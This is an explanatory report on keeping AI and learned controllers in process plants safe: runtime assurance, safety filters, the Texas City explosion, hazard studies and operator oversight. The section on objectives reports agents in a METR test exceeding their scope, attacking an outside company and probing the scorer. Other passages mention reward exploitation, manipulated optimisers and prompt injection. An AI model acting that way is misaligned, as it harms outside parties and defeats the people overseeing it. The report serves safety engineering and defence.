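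Pooling operating experience from real plants avoids the simulator's errors. A hundred plants with the same controller would accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months. But companies generally train a controller for a particular unit, so a hundred installations may run a hundred different policies. Their combined record is then better evidence about the supplier's method than about any one policy.

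An average failure rate can also hide an unreliable site. Suppose 34 plants each run for a year without a failure, which supports an average failure rate of 0.09 a year. One of them could still have a controller that fails once a year on average, because such a controller has a 37% chance of running for a year without failing. Four months of pooled data also leave out most of the seasons, and a flaw shared by every copy of the controller may not appear until a particular kind of cold spell affects every plant in the region at once.

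A company that can't wait for better evidence can design for the evidence it has. If its controller has run for four years without a failure, the company would use 0.75 failures a year in the tank's calculation. The trip must then fail no more than 1 time in 2,250, which requires SIL 3. Or the company could add a mechanical float valve that closes the inlet at 4.3 m and uses none of the controller's sensors, wiring or software. If that valve works nine times out of ten, the trip can fail up to 1 time in 225, and SIL 2 is enough again.

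## How can an AI controller be kept within safe limits?

It would take an impractical 34 years to find out whether one learned controller is as reliable as ordinary control. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by putting a simpler component between the controller and the plant to override commands that would lead to danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls this runtime assurance. The safety argument then depends on the added component, regardless of which controller it supervises, so a company can retrain the AI without repeating the proof.

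Fighter jets already have such a system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out and the aircraft went into a dive. The software calculated that it was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Nobody seems to have published a comparable case from a process plant with an AI controller, and most tests of these designs are simulations.

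### Limits on single commands

The weakest protection is a clamp, which limits every command to a fixed range. If the tank's inlet valve may open between 10% and 70% and the AI outputs 90%, the valve goes to 70%. A rate limit restricts how fast a command can change, for example by letting the valve move at most 5 percentage points a minute. Both take only a few lines of PLC code, which engineers can test thoroughly.

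A rate limit should usually be stricter for opening than for closing. At 5 percentage points a minute, a fully open inlet valve takes 20 minutes to shut, and the tank keeps filling for much of that time.

Neither limit takes the level into account. When the tank is at 3.0 m, the greatest net inflow is harmless for ten minutes but causes a spill if it continues for 67 minutes. To rule out every overflow, a clamp would have to never let in more than the pump draws off, and then the level could never rise. Vyas and Mercangöz similarly warn that the setpoint limits in their simulated acetone plant restrict what an agent may request but don't guarantee that the process stays safe on its way to the new setpoint.

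Engineers can also restrict the kind of decision the AI makes. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* compares two ways of running a simulated chemical batch process. Agents that optimized an operating recipe learned without the stability problems seen in agents that controlled the process directly.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

A process can still be within its safe limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. A reactor just below its temperature limit is in the same position if the temperature is rising and the cooling valve is already wide open. A safeguard therefore has to act while recovery is still possible.

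The Simplex architecture keeps an AI controller within safe limits by adding a baseline controller and a monitor. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the process. The baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. Before a command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the baseline controller could still recover from the resulting state. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as a real example of the principle. The aircraft's sophisticated normal controller should keep it within the range that a second controller, which uses control laws from the older 747, can handle.

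The difficult part is deciding when to switch from the AI controller to the baseline controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method. Engineers first work out the region of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the process safe indefinitely. They then shrink this region by the furthest the process could move between two checks.

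On the invented tank, we can require the level to stay below 4.4 m, which leaves some space below the trip. The baseline controller shuts the inlet valve, which takes three minutes. In the worst case, the tank fills at the full rate until the valve is shut and the level rises by 0.09 m, so levels up to 4.31 m are recoverable. If the monitor checks once a minute, the level can rise another 0.03 m between checks, so the monitor must switch to the baseline controller at 4.28 m. If it checked every ten minutes, it would have to switch at 4.01 m.

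A process with many interacting variables needs more complex mathematics. One method, reachability analysis, starts from the forbidden states and works backwards to find every state from which no available action can avoid them. Doing this on a grid soon becomes impossible as variables are added, because with 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual limit at fewer than six variables, whereas the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant has 41 measurements. Engineers therefore often use a smaller region that they can prove safe, so the baseline controller takes over earlier than necessary.

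After a switch, someone has to decide when the AI may resume control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design as one in which the baseline controller stays in control permanently. A single high level in the tank would then end the use of the AI. Returning control to the AI at 4.27 m would be little better, because the two controllers might swap every few minutes. Waiting until the level has fallen to, say, 3.5 m avoids this.

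### Trimming a command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the AI's command entirely, while a safety filter changes it as little as necessary. One type of filter uses a control barrier function, a measure of the safety margin that stays positive while the process is safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. They proved that a process never leaves its safe region if its commands always meet a condition on how the margin changes. For a controller that acts at regular intervals, Wabersich and colleagues, who work at Bosch, use the condition

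h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

where h is the margin and s, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of it that one step may use up. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the AI's request.

For the tank, the margin is 4.4 m minus the level, and the level may rise by at most a tenth of that margin each minute. At 3.0 m the margin is 1.4 m, so the level may rise by 0.14 m in the next minute. The greatest net inflow would raise it by 0.03 m, so the filter passes the request unchanged. At 4.2 m the margin is 0.2 m, so the level may rise by 0.02 m, which in this tank is 0.2 m³ a minute. The filter therefore cuts a request of 0.005 m³/s to about 0.0033 m³/s.

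| Level | Margin | Greatest net inflow the filter permits | Result of a request for 0.005 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 1.4 m | 0.0233 m³/s | unchanged |
| 4.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.0050 m³/s | unchanged |
| 4.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.0033 m³/s | cut by a third |
| 4.3 m | 0.1 m | 0.0017 m³/s | cut by two thirds |
| 4.4 m | 0 | 0 | no net inflow |

Each step uses at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the level approaches 4.4 m without reaching it. If the AI keeps commanding the maximum inflow, starting at 4.1 m, the level is about 4.30 m after ten minutes and 4.36 m after twenty.

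With s = 1, the filter would let one step use up the whole margin. It would allow the full inflow up to a level of 4.37 m and require the valve to be shut a minute later. The valve takes three minutes to shut, so the level could reach 4.49 m, one centimetre below the trip. Wabersich and colleagues recommend smaller values of s when actuators are slow or measurements are noisy.

They tested their filter on an electric motor, where each step had to be computed within 150 microseconds. By solving the optimisation in advance and storing the answer as 127 cases, they kept the longest possible calculation to about 28 microseconds. Smaller values of s made the filter intervene earlier and more smoothly, as the theory predicts. The test suggests that filters can run quickly enough for fast factory equipment. However, the motor model has only two state variables and the test command was a step in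 voltage, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that supervises a learned controller on a distillation column.

*Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026) simulates a system closer to a process plant, with four tanks that each have their own controller. The controllers kept the levels within 2 m of a 3 m target while exchanging data only intermittently. But the test was easy, because the band is wide and the levels in this model drift back to 3 m even with no control.

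### A backup plan at every step

A predictive safety filter checks each command the AI proposes, so it doesn't need a map of the whole safe region. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), by Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger, describes the method. The filter uses a model of the process to look for later moves that would bring the process to a small region where a simple controller can keep it safe for as long as necessary. If the filter finds such a plan, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the plant carries out the rest of the plan from the previous step.

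*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the filter that first tries to adjust the AI's command to the nearest one that still leaves a backup plan. The calculation closely resembles model predictive control, except that the score measures closeness to the AI's request instead of the plant's economic performance.

In the tank example, the predictive filter could plan to follow the AI's command for one minute and then shut the valve over the next three. Starting from 4.2 m, the level would rise to 4.32 m at worst, so the filter passes the full request that the barrier filter cut by a third. Above 4.28 m, the plan could take the level past 4.4 m, so the filter starts to reduce the command. This boundary is the same as for Simplex because the fallback is the same, but the predictive filter computes it while the plant runs.

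Model predictive shielding is a simpler method that simulates one fixed backup procedure instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that the method simulates the AI's command followed by the backup, and carries out the backup instead if the result would be unsafe. This resembles the simulation check on language-model proposals, but it also requires every command to leave a way back to safety.

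### When the level reading is wrong

Simplex and both types of filter depend on measurements. If the tank's level sensor reads 0.5 m low, the barrier filter overestimates the margin by 0.5 m and lets the true level approach 4.9 m.

| True level | Sensor reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 4.0 m | A trip with its own sensor stops the filling. |
| 4.6 m | 4.1 m | Without that trip, the filter starts to cut the inflow. |
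| 4.9 m | 4.4 m | The filter permits no further rise. |
| 5.0 m | 4.5 m | A trip on the shared sensor acts as the tank overflows. |

The separate trip stops the filling before the filter cuts any commands. If the two shared a sensor, the filter would hold the level just short of the rim, but the trip could no longer prevent a spill if anything else went wrong. If the sensor read 0.6 m low, the filter's limit would be at the rim. A sensor stuck at 2.9 m is worse, because the calculated margin stays at 1.5 m and the filter passes every request until the tank overflows. A filter that uses the controller's sensor is therefore not an independent protection layer and can't replace the trip.

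Simulations can miss the risk that one faulty sensor both misleads the controller and disables the safety trips. In Alhazmi's experiments on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, the interlocks acted on the plant's true state instead of on sensor readings, so no faulty sensor could disable them. The results therefore don't cover plants whose controller and trips share an instrument.

Engineers can allow for a known error by tightening the limit. If the sensor may read up to 0.5 m low, a filter limit of 3.9 m keeps the true level below 4.4 m. The tighter limit takes away 5 m³ of the 14 m³ between the tank's normal level and the old limit, and it does not protect against a stuck sensor.

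### Limits learned in training

Instead of correcting commands, engineers can train the controller to respect limits. The usual mathematical form maximises the reward subject to

E[total cost] ≤ d

where the cost measures violations, d is the permitted amount, and E means the average over many runs. The average is the weakness of this method for rare, serious accidents. If the tank fills once a day and the permitted amount is one overflow per 1,000 fills, a controller that causes a spill about every three years has met its target.

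*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety from hard safety, which requires the process to meet its limits at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety both during and after learning, but standard constrained training mostly offers statistical safety once learning has finished. A controller's learned behavior may also fail in conditions unlike its training, whereas a filter checks each command against the current measurements.

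The two approaches can work together. Schoellig and colleagues trained a simulated controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. A filter kept the cart within its permitted stretch of track throughout training, and the controller needed fewer trials to perform well. In *FAITH* (2026), another simulation study, controllers earned less reward and were slightly less safe if their training had not taken the filter's corrections into account. Controllers that trained through a fixed filter reached safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two settings, compared with 21.5% in one test without a filter. Even the 100% result does not prove that the controller will always be safe, because the filter was itself learned.

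A filter also can't fix a bad objective. An optimiser that fills the tank to save electricity could pass every command through the filter unchanged and still keep the level just below 4.4 m all day, with the high alarm sounding continuously. A company should treat frequent corrections by the filter as a sign that something is wrong with the controller. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

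### What the protection costs

The filter's guarantee holds only if its model describes the plant well enough. On the tank, the filter calculates net inflow using a flow meter at the outlet, which measures how much the pump draws off. If the meter reads 0.001 m³/s too high, the true net inflow always exceeds the calculated one by that amount, and the level rises past 4.4 m. Wabersich and colleagues' rule limits the overshoot by requiring each step to recover a share of it. With a share of one tenth, the level settles at 4.46 m, still below the trip at 4.5 m. If the meter error were twice as large, the level would reach the trip.

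Predictive filters have the same weakness. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second calculation that permits temporary violations, always has a solution, and steers the process back to where the normal filter works.

Some researchers avoid needing the model by training the filter as well as the controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a neural-network filter greatly reduced violations on simulated robot tasks, but without a formal guarantee, which is much of the reason for adding a filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a learned filter the form of a small optimisation problem to keep it verifiable, and tests it in simulation on systems including a four-tank process.

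Caution also reduces production. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes that methods which satisfy the limits under every possible disturbance can restrict a system unnecessarily. In the ten minutes after the level passes 4.1 m, the barrier filter lets in about 2 m³, while the unfiltered controller would have let in 3 m³. The unit upstream has to store the difference or slow down. A company may hardly notice this if the tank is seldom that full, but it would lose output every day if the tank normally ran near its limit.

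The filter can itself cause control problems. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026) show in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* that switching between filtered and unfiltered control can make a loop unstable even if each is stable alone. Engineers must therefore test the controller and the filter together, which weakens the claim that they can replace the AI without further checks. The filter's calculation may also have no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) examine in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* cases where the safety condition conflicts with the actuators' limits, such as when a valve would have to close faster than its motor allows.

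Processes with no simple safe fallback are the hardest to protect. The simulated vehicles in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* can always stop. In a plant, however, shutting a tank's inlet protects the tank but starts to fill the vessel upstream. If that vessel has room for 15 minutes of flow, the backup plan must also stop the unit that feeds it within 15 minutes, and the safety filter needs a model of that unit as well.

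An exothermic reactor needs a fallback that keeps the cooling running. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) mentions backup plans that return a system to states it has safely visited. For a reactor, such a state could be a low feed rate with full cooling, at which the plant has run steadily. But if deposits have since built up on the cooling surfaces, the same settings may no longer be safe.

A complicated fallback may also be impractical to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method allows the use of a fallback that nobody has proved safe in every situation, but the checks can approve a safe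 way out only if one exists. If a reactor loses its cooling, the controller may have no command that would make it safe, and the reactor then depends on separate equipment, such as an emergency cooling supply or a relief valve.

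## How do semi-autonomous plants go wrong?

Relief valves, trips and emergency cooling protect a plant only if they exist and work. Nobody seems to have published an investigation of a process-plant accident caused by a learned controller. The Texas City refinery explosion of 2005 involved no AI, but several of the mechanisms behind it would also endanger a plant run by a learned controller.

### The Texas City explosion

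On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the accident almost minute by minute. Operators were restarting a distillation tower, 52 m tall and 3.8 m across, after a month of maintenance. Flammable hydrocarbons entered near the middle of the tower, a furnace heated the liquid at the bottom, and the heavy product left through a valve that controlled the liquid level.

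The level instrument covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom of the tower. One alarm was set to sound when the instrument's reading passed 72%, or 2.3 m, and a separate switch should have set off another at 2.4 m. The night shift filled the tower until the reading reached 99%, when the liquid was actually at 4 m, above the instrument's range. The first alarm sounded, the second did not, and nobody noticed.

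The written procedure called for a level of 50%. Operators usually went higher because the level tended to drop during start-up, and the furnace would shut down if liquid stopped flowing to it from the bottom of the tower. When the day shift resumed the start-up just before 10 a.m., the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve shut because he believed he had been told not to send heavy product to storage. Feed entered the tower at roughly 130 m³ an hour for about three hours, while almost nothing flowed out.

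| Time | Level reading | Height the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 a.m. | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level reading fell because the instrument worked by buoyancy. It measured the liquid's upward push on a body hanging in it, which increased as the level rose. Once the liquid covered the whole body, the push depended only on the liquid's density, and hot hydrocarbons are less dense than cold ones. Tests after the accident showed that the submerged instrument would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. At about 150 °C, the liquid at the bottom of the tower was 0.55 times as dense as water, so the screen showed 78% (0.55 ÷ 0.705). The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading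 looked right to him.

At 12:41 the pressure rose because the liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating, vented some gas and turned down the furnace. The operator also began to open the outlet, and by 1:02 as much liquid was leaving as entering. This was the right action, but much too late. The hot liquid leaving the tower also warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so the tower's contents expanded further and approached boiling.

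At 1:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, which ran 45 m down to three relief valves. Its weight raised the pressure at the valves from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar, and they opened for six minutes. They discharged nearly 200 m³ into a drum whose stack, a 1950s design, opened to the air instead of leading to a flare. Liquid shot out of the stack, and an idling diesel truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people who died were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 37 m to the drum.

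The tower had no automatic trip to stop the feed when the level got too high. The switch for the second alarm was worn and jammed, and the sight glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. BP's supervisors knew the level instrument needed repair but put off the work until after the start-up. One supervisor stopped the checks of other instruments for lack of time, then initialled the form as if technicians had finished them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traces these lapses to cost-cutting and weak oversight throughout the company, and says blaming the operators misses the underlying causes.

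Other towers have overfilled in similar ways. In 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled, as did one at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In December 2005, nine months after the explosion, BP overfilled a tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, where a newly installed level instrument had failed.

### What a learned controller would have seen

A learned controller at Texas City would have received a falling level reading, a rising temperature and, later, a rising pressure. It would also have received a false outlet flow reading of about 27 m³ an hour, because the outlet meter showed a flow even when the valve was shut.

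Ordinary automatic control might well have prevented the accident despite the false level reading. The procedure required the level loop to run in automatic mode with a setpoint of 50%. The reading never fell below about 78% before the tower overflowed, so a PID loop would have kept opening the outlet, which could carry more than the feed supplied, assuming the storage tanks had room. A learned controller rewarded for holding 50% would probably have done the same.

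A controller trained on the plant's records might have kept the valve shut, because most of the 19 start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedure and crews habitually ran with a high level. If the controller had instead been trained in a simulator whose designers assumed that a submerged level instrument stays at 100%, its training would never have included a falling reading in a filling tower.

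The level reading was inconsistent with the flows. Even if 27 m³ an hour had really been leaving the tower, it would still have been gaining about 105 m³ an hour. With a cross-section of 11 m², its level should have risen by more than 9 m an hour. The control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

Neve, in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, claims that a modern AI model monitoring such balances could have prevented the disaster at minimal cost. The model could plausibly have detected the discrepancy, but simple subtraction could have too, and Britain's HSE had already recommended displaying such balances, where appropriate, after the Milford Haven accident. Someone would also have had to believe the model's warning, and the crew regarded it as normal for the first level alarm to stay active throughout the start-up. An automatic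 trip with a working sensor would not have depended on anyone believing a warning.

Distrusting a good sensor can be dangerous too. Neve describes an AI that recommended replacing a temperature sensor when the fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still sticking, and the furnace caught fire. He doesn't name the plant or give a date or source, so the story illustrates how this could happen but is weak evidence that it does.

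### Objectives that leave something out

The crews' habit of keeping the level high was a sensible way to keep the furnace supplied with liquid, but it did not account for the danger of too much liquid. BP's management made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its safety goals and rewards focused on injuries to individual workers, and the refinery's low injury rate was a misleading guide to the risk of an explosion.

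A learned controller can quickly and consistently cause damage that its reward doesn't measure. Suppose the reward for a distillation column covers product quality and steam use but not valve movement. The controller learns to make tiny adjustments every ten seconds because they save a little steam. The valve now moves 8,640 times a day, compared with 200 under the old PID loop. If it wears out after a million movements, it lasts less than four months instead of almost 14 years. Until the valve sticks, the records show only better control. To fix this, someone has to think of adding a penalty for each movement to the reward.

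General-purpose agents have gone much further beyond their task. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that OpenAI agents in a cyber-security test had exceeded their assigned scope and attacked an outside company. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. A narrow valve controller has no tools for writing code or contacting other systems, so it can exploit a badly written reward only by moving its valves. The finding therefore matters more for language-model agents with access to a plant's networks.

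### Running close to the limits

The most profitable operating point for an optimiser to choose is often at a limit. Suppose a reactor yields more product at higher temperatures and trips at 200 °C. Its temperature varies randomly around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The control system takes a reading every minute, and we assume the readings are independent and normally distributed.

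| Setpoint | Average time between readings above 200 °C | Average time between failures of a trip that fails 1 time in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 190 °C | 6.6 years | 2,000 years |
| 192 °C | 22 days | 18 years |

A rise of only 2 °C makes the trip necessary about 110 times as often. The trip works as well as before, but the company now relies on it every three weeks. Real temperatures don't vary this neatly, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but the frequency of trips does tend to rise this steeply near a limit.

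The change is easy to miss because nothing has technically gone wrong. Texas City had a computer system for recording when units ran outside their limits, but it had no upper limit for the level in this tower, so it did not record the high levels in earlier start-ups. Nobody had activated its reports to managers either. A company that installs an optimiser needs to count how often the process comes near a trip as well as how often it trips.

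### Conditions the controller has not met

A neural network produces a command for any set of readings, even one far outside its training data, and the command alone does not show whether it is reliable. Engineers can check that each reading lies within the range covered in training, but this misses new combinations of familiar values. At Texas City, a falling level and a rising temperature were both normal in a start-up, but a falling level was abnormal with the feed running and the outlet shut.

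A model can also lose accuracy when plant conditions change and it receives data unlike its training data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls this "model drift" and lists changes to the production process as one cause. New feedstock can cause drift within hours, and fouling can cause it over months.

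Fouling is harder to notice. In a hypothetical column, deposits reduce the steam valve's effect by 1% a week. An automatic check compares each week with the one before and warns if the effect has dropped by more than 5%. It never warns, although the valve has lost 41% of its effect after a year. If the check compared each week with tests from when the column was clean, it would warn in the sixth week.

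A PID loop with integral action would compensate for the weaker valve until the valve was fully open. A learned policy that outputs valve positions directly, without such a correction, would leave the column too cool. Retraining the policy on recent data fixes this, but when the maintenance crew cleans the heat exchanger, the same valve movement suddenly delivers 1.7 times as much heat as it did in that data.

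The level instrument at Texas City was calibrated in a way that no longer suited the process. Nobody had updated its data sheet since 1975, when the tower handled a different feed, and the technicians who calibrated the instrument did not normally receive the sheet.

### Controllers in conflict

Controllers that each work correctly can still cause trouble together. In another invented example, two distillation columns draw steam from one pipe, and each needs 10 tonnes an hour. Each column's learned controller was trained while the other column ran steadily. In training, opening the steam valve always brought more steam.

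If a boiler supplies only 18 tonnes of steam an hour to two columns that together need 20, each column's controller opens its valve to get its missing tonne. This takes steam from the other column, so the other controller opens its valve further. Soon both valves are fully open and neither column has enough steam. When the boiler recovers, both columns receive too much steam before the valves can close. Testing either controller alone would reveal no error.

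The usual remedy is to let a higher-level controller divide the steam, for example by reducing the feed to the less valuable column. The engineers then need to test all three controllers together, including with one of them in manual mode.

### Updates that change behaviour

An update can make a controller fail fewer simulated tests yet be more dangerous in the plant. Suppose the old version on the invented tank fails in two of 1,000 simulated situations and the new version fails in only one. The old version fails on two odd combinations of readings that together occur once in ten years, whereas the new version fails when the outlet pump stops, which happens once a year. The supplier reports that failures have halved, but in the plant they have become ten times as frequent. Detecting this requires comparing the versions case by case instead of comparing their totals.

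The supplier of a language-model agent may replace the model on its own servers without anyone at the plant touching the software. The agent can then respond to the same alarm with a different plan, and a validator that caught the old model's typical mistakes may not catch the new one's. CISA recommends contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose how their products use AI and any finding that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. It also wants the operating company to be able to switch AI features off.

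Requiring safety reviews for changes helps only if people follow the requirement. The Texas City refinery required a review for changes to equipment, procedures and staffing, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery had made several changes to a tower's start-up procedure without one.

### Manipulated data and instructions

An attacker can deliberately cause the same failures as an accidental fault. CISA and its partners warn that attackers could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to make the system produce wrong results or bypass safety measures. They also cite prompt injection, in which text processed by a language model contains instructions that the model's owner never intended it to follow.

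Koelemij (2026), a process-automation consultant, argues in the essay *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the worst case may not look like an attack. A manipulated optimiser could keep working while it moves setpoints in small steps that each look plausible, until the plant has lost its margin. He gives no example of this happening, but an optimiser with a badly chosen objective could cause the same drift without an attacker.

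Koelemij also distinguishes what an AI can do from what it has permission to change. The distinction is useful because a company can restrict permissions without understanding the model. He would deny AI systems permission to alter trip settings or bypass safeguards. According to the governments' guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

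### Sixty accident reports

*Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) looks for patterns in 60 US accident reports. Thirty are Chemical Safety Board reports on process plants, and 30 are National Transportation Safety Board reports on vehicles with at least partial automation. The researchers used a ChatGPT-based tool to extract the cause, the sensors, the system's response and the human role from each report. They had refined the tool on ten other reports, and they checked its output by hand.

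Accidents in the process plants usually began inside the system, with worn equipment, drifting instruments or an unintended chemical reaction, while vehicle accidents more often began outside it, with pedestrians, cyclists or other cars. The study then assigned each accident to one type of failure. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of accidents.

| Type of failure | Process plants | Vehicles |
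|---|---|---|
| Human error | 8 | 6 |
| Over-reliance on automation | 6 | 9 |
| Passive monitoring | 5 | 11 |
| Confusion about the system's mode | 4 | 3 |
| Late or missed maintenance or inspection | 7 | 1 |

Wen and colleagues count the first four types as human-related, which puts the human-related share at 77% for process plants and 97% for vehicles. These shares are high largely because of the choice of categories. None covers bad design or a sensor that misreads its surroundings, although sensor misperception triggered five of the vehicle accidents. Texas City is too old to be in the sample, but it would fit at least three of the five types.

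None of the 30 process-plant accidents involved AI, as the paper acknowledges. It treats people's trouble with ordinary automation as a warning of what AI might bring, which is a reasonable guess, but the study can't test it. One researcher extracted all the data, and his co-authors reviewed his work informally instead of classifying the reports independently.

Accident reports also leave out the accidents that people prevented. Human intervention fully succeeded in only two of the process-plant cases, but when an operator closes a valve in time, there is usually no accident to investigate, so that figure doesn't measure how often operators catch a failing controller.

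### Finding failures beforehand

Engineers commonly look for hazards in process plants with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team from different disciplines goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level. Each combination is a deviation from what the designers intended. For "more level" in the invented tank, the team looks for possible causes, such as a stopped outlet pump, then considers the overflow that would follow and the safeguards against it, which are the alarm and trip. If these seem inadequate, the team recommends others.

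BP's refinery carried out three HAZOPs on the Texas City unit, in 1993, 1998 and 2003. None identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid into the drum with the open stack. This was poor use of the method more than a flaw in it, since a HAZOP should examine deviations such as "no flow" at the outlet. A separate safety review judged overfilling not credible because the tower had a level instrument and an alarm. The refinery then left both off its list of critical instruments, so they did not get the maintenance that the review's conclusion depended on.

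HAZOP has a different weakness with AI, which is that the team can list "controller fails" as a cause of high level without learning when a working controller would give a dangerous command. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, focuses on the commands. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and draws who or what controls each part of the plant, and with what information. It then asks when each command would be unsafe, using four kinds of unsafe control action.

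| Kind of unsafe control action | Example on the invented tank | One possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires. | It leaves the inlet open as the level passes 4.0 m. | The level reading is stuck at 2.9 m. |
| It gives a command that creates a hazard. | It opens the inlet wider after the outlet pump has stopped. | Its training never included a stopped pump. |
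| It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. | It starts to close the inlet at 4.45 m. | Readings reach it after a delay. |
| It stops a command too soon or continues it too long. | It stops closing the inlet with the valve half open. | An update shortened the time allowed for the movement. |

A controller can cause a demand on the trip just by acting late. The level can rise by up to 0.09 m while the inlet valve closes, so a controller that starts closing the valve at 4.45 m could let the level reach 4.54 m, above the trip at 4.5 m. To avoid this at the greatest net inflow, it must start closing the valve by 4.41 m. The team can write this as a requirement and test it.

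Commands that look cautious can be unsafe too. If the controller keeps the inlet closed too long, the tank empties and the outlet pump may run dry, while the vessel upstream fills up. If a language-model agent switches on a pump it doesn't need, as GPT-4o-mini did in the mixing-module tests, and the extra flow is dangerous, that command belongs in the second row.

At Texas City, the missing command was to open the outlet. An STPA team would ask why a competent operator might leave it shut while feed was entering. Possible reasons include an unclear instruction, a falling level reading and a meter that showed a false outflow. STPA treats both people and software as controllers, so the team would ask the same question if a learned controller took over the valve. STPA also suits the two columns that share steam, because the drawing shows that both controllers depend on the same supply.

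HAZOP and STPA can both miss hazards the team doesn't think of, and neither gives a failure rate. For a learned controller, the team has to turn the STPA table into tests. In a simulator, engineers can freeze the level reading at 2.9 m, stop the outlet pump, and delay the readings by two minutes. They can then repeat every test after each update. HAZOP remains useful because the team traces a deviation through the pipes and vessels to where the liquid ends up, which at Texas City was an open stack near occupied trailers.

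## Can the control-room operator catch the machine's errors?

Hazard studies miss some hazards, and companies then rely on the control-room operator to notice and step in. With a learned controller, operators who used to adjust the valves spend most of the shift watching software do it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails. These are the hardest tasks, and operators get little practice for them because the software does the routine work.

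Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. When operators have to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so it is hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections.

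Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been watching has to develop that understanding during the emergency.

Even monitoring is difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Having operators write down readings helps little, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

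The operator can't check the software's decisions as they happen either, because the company installed it to decide faster or better than a person. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and automatic control can keep them looking acceptable while equipment fails. If the outlet pump on the invented tank slowly wears out, the controller closes the inlet a little further each day and the level stays at 3.0 m. A PID loop would also hide the wear. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automatic system to monitor for unusual movements too, in this case an inlet valve closed further than it used to be.

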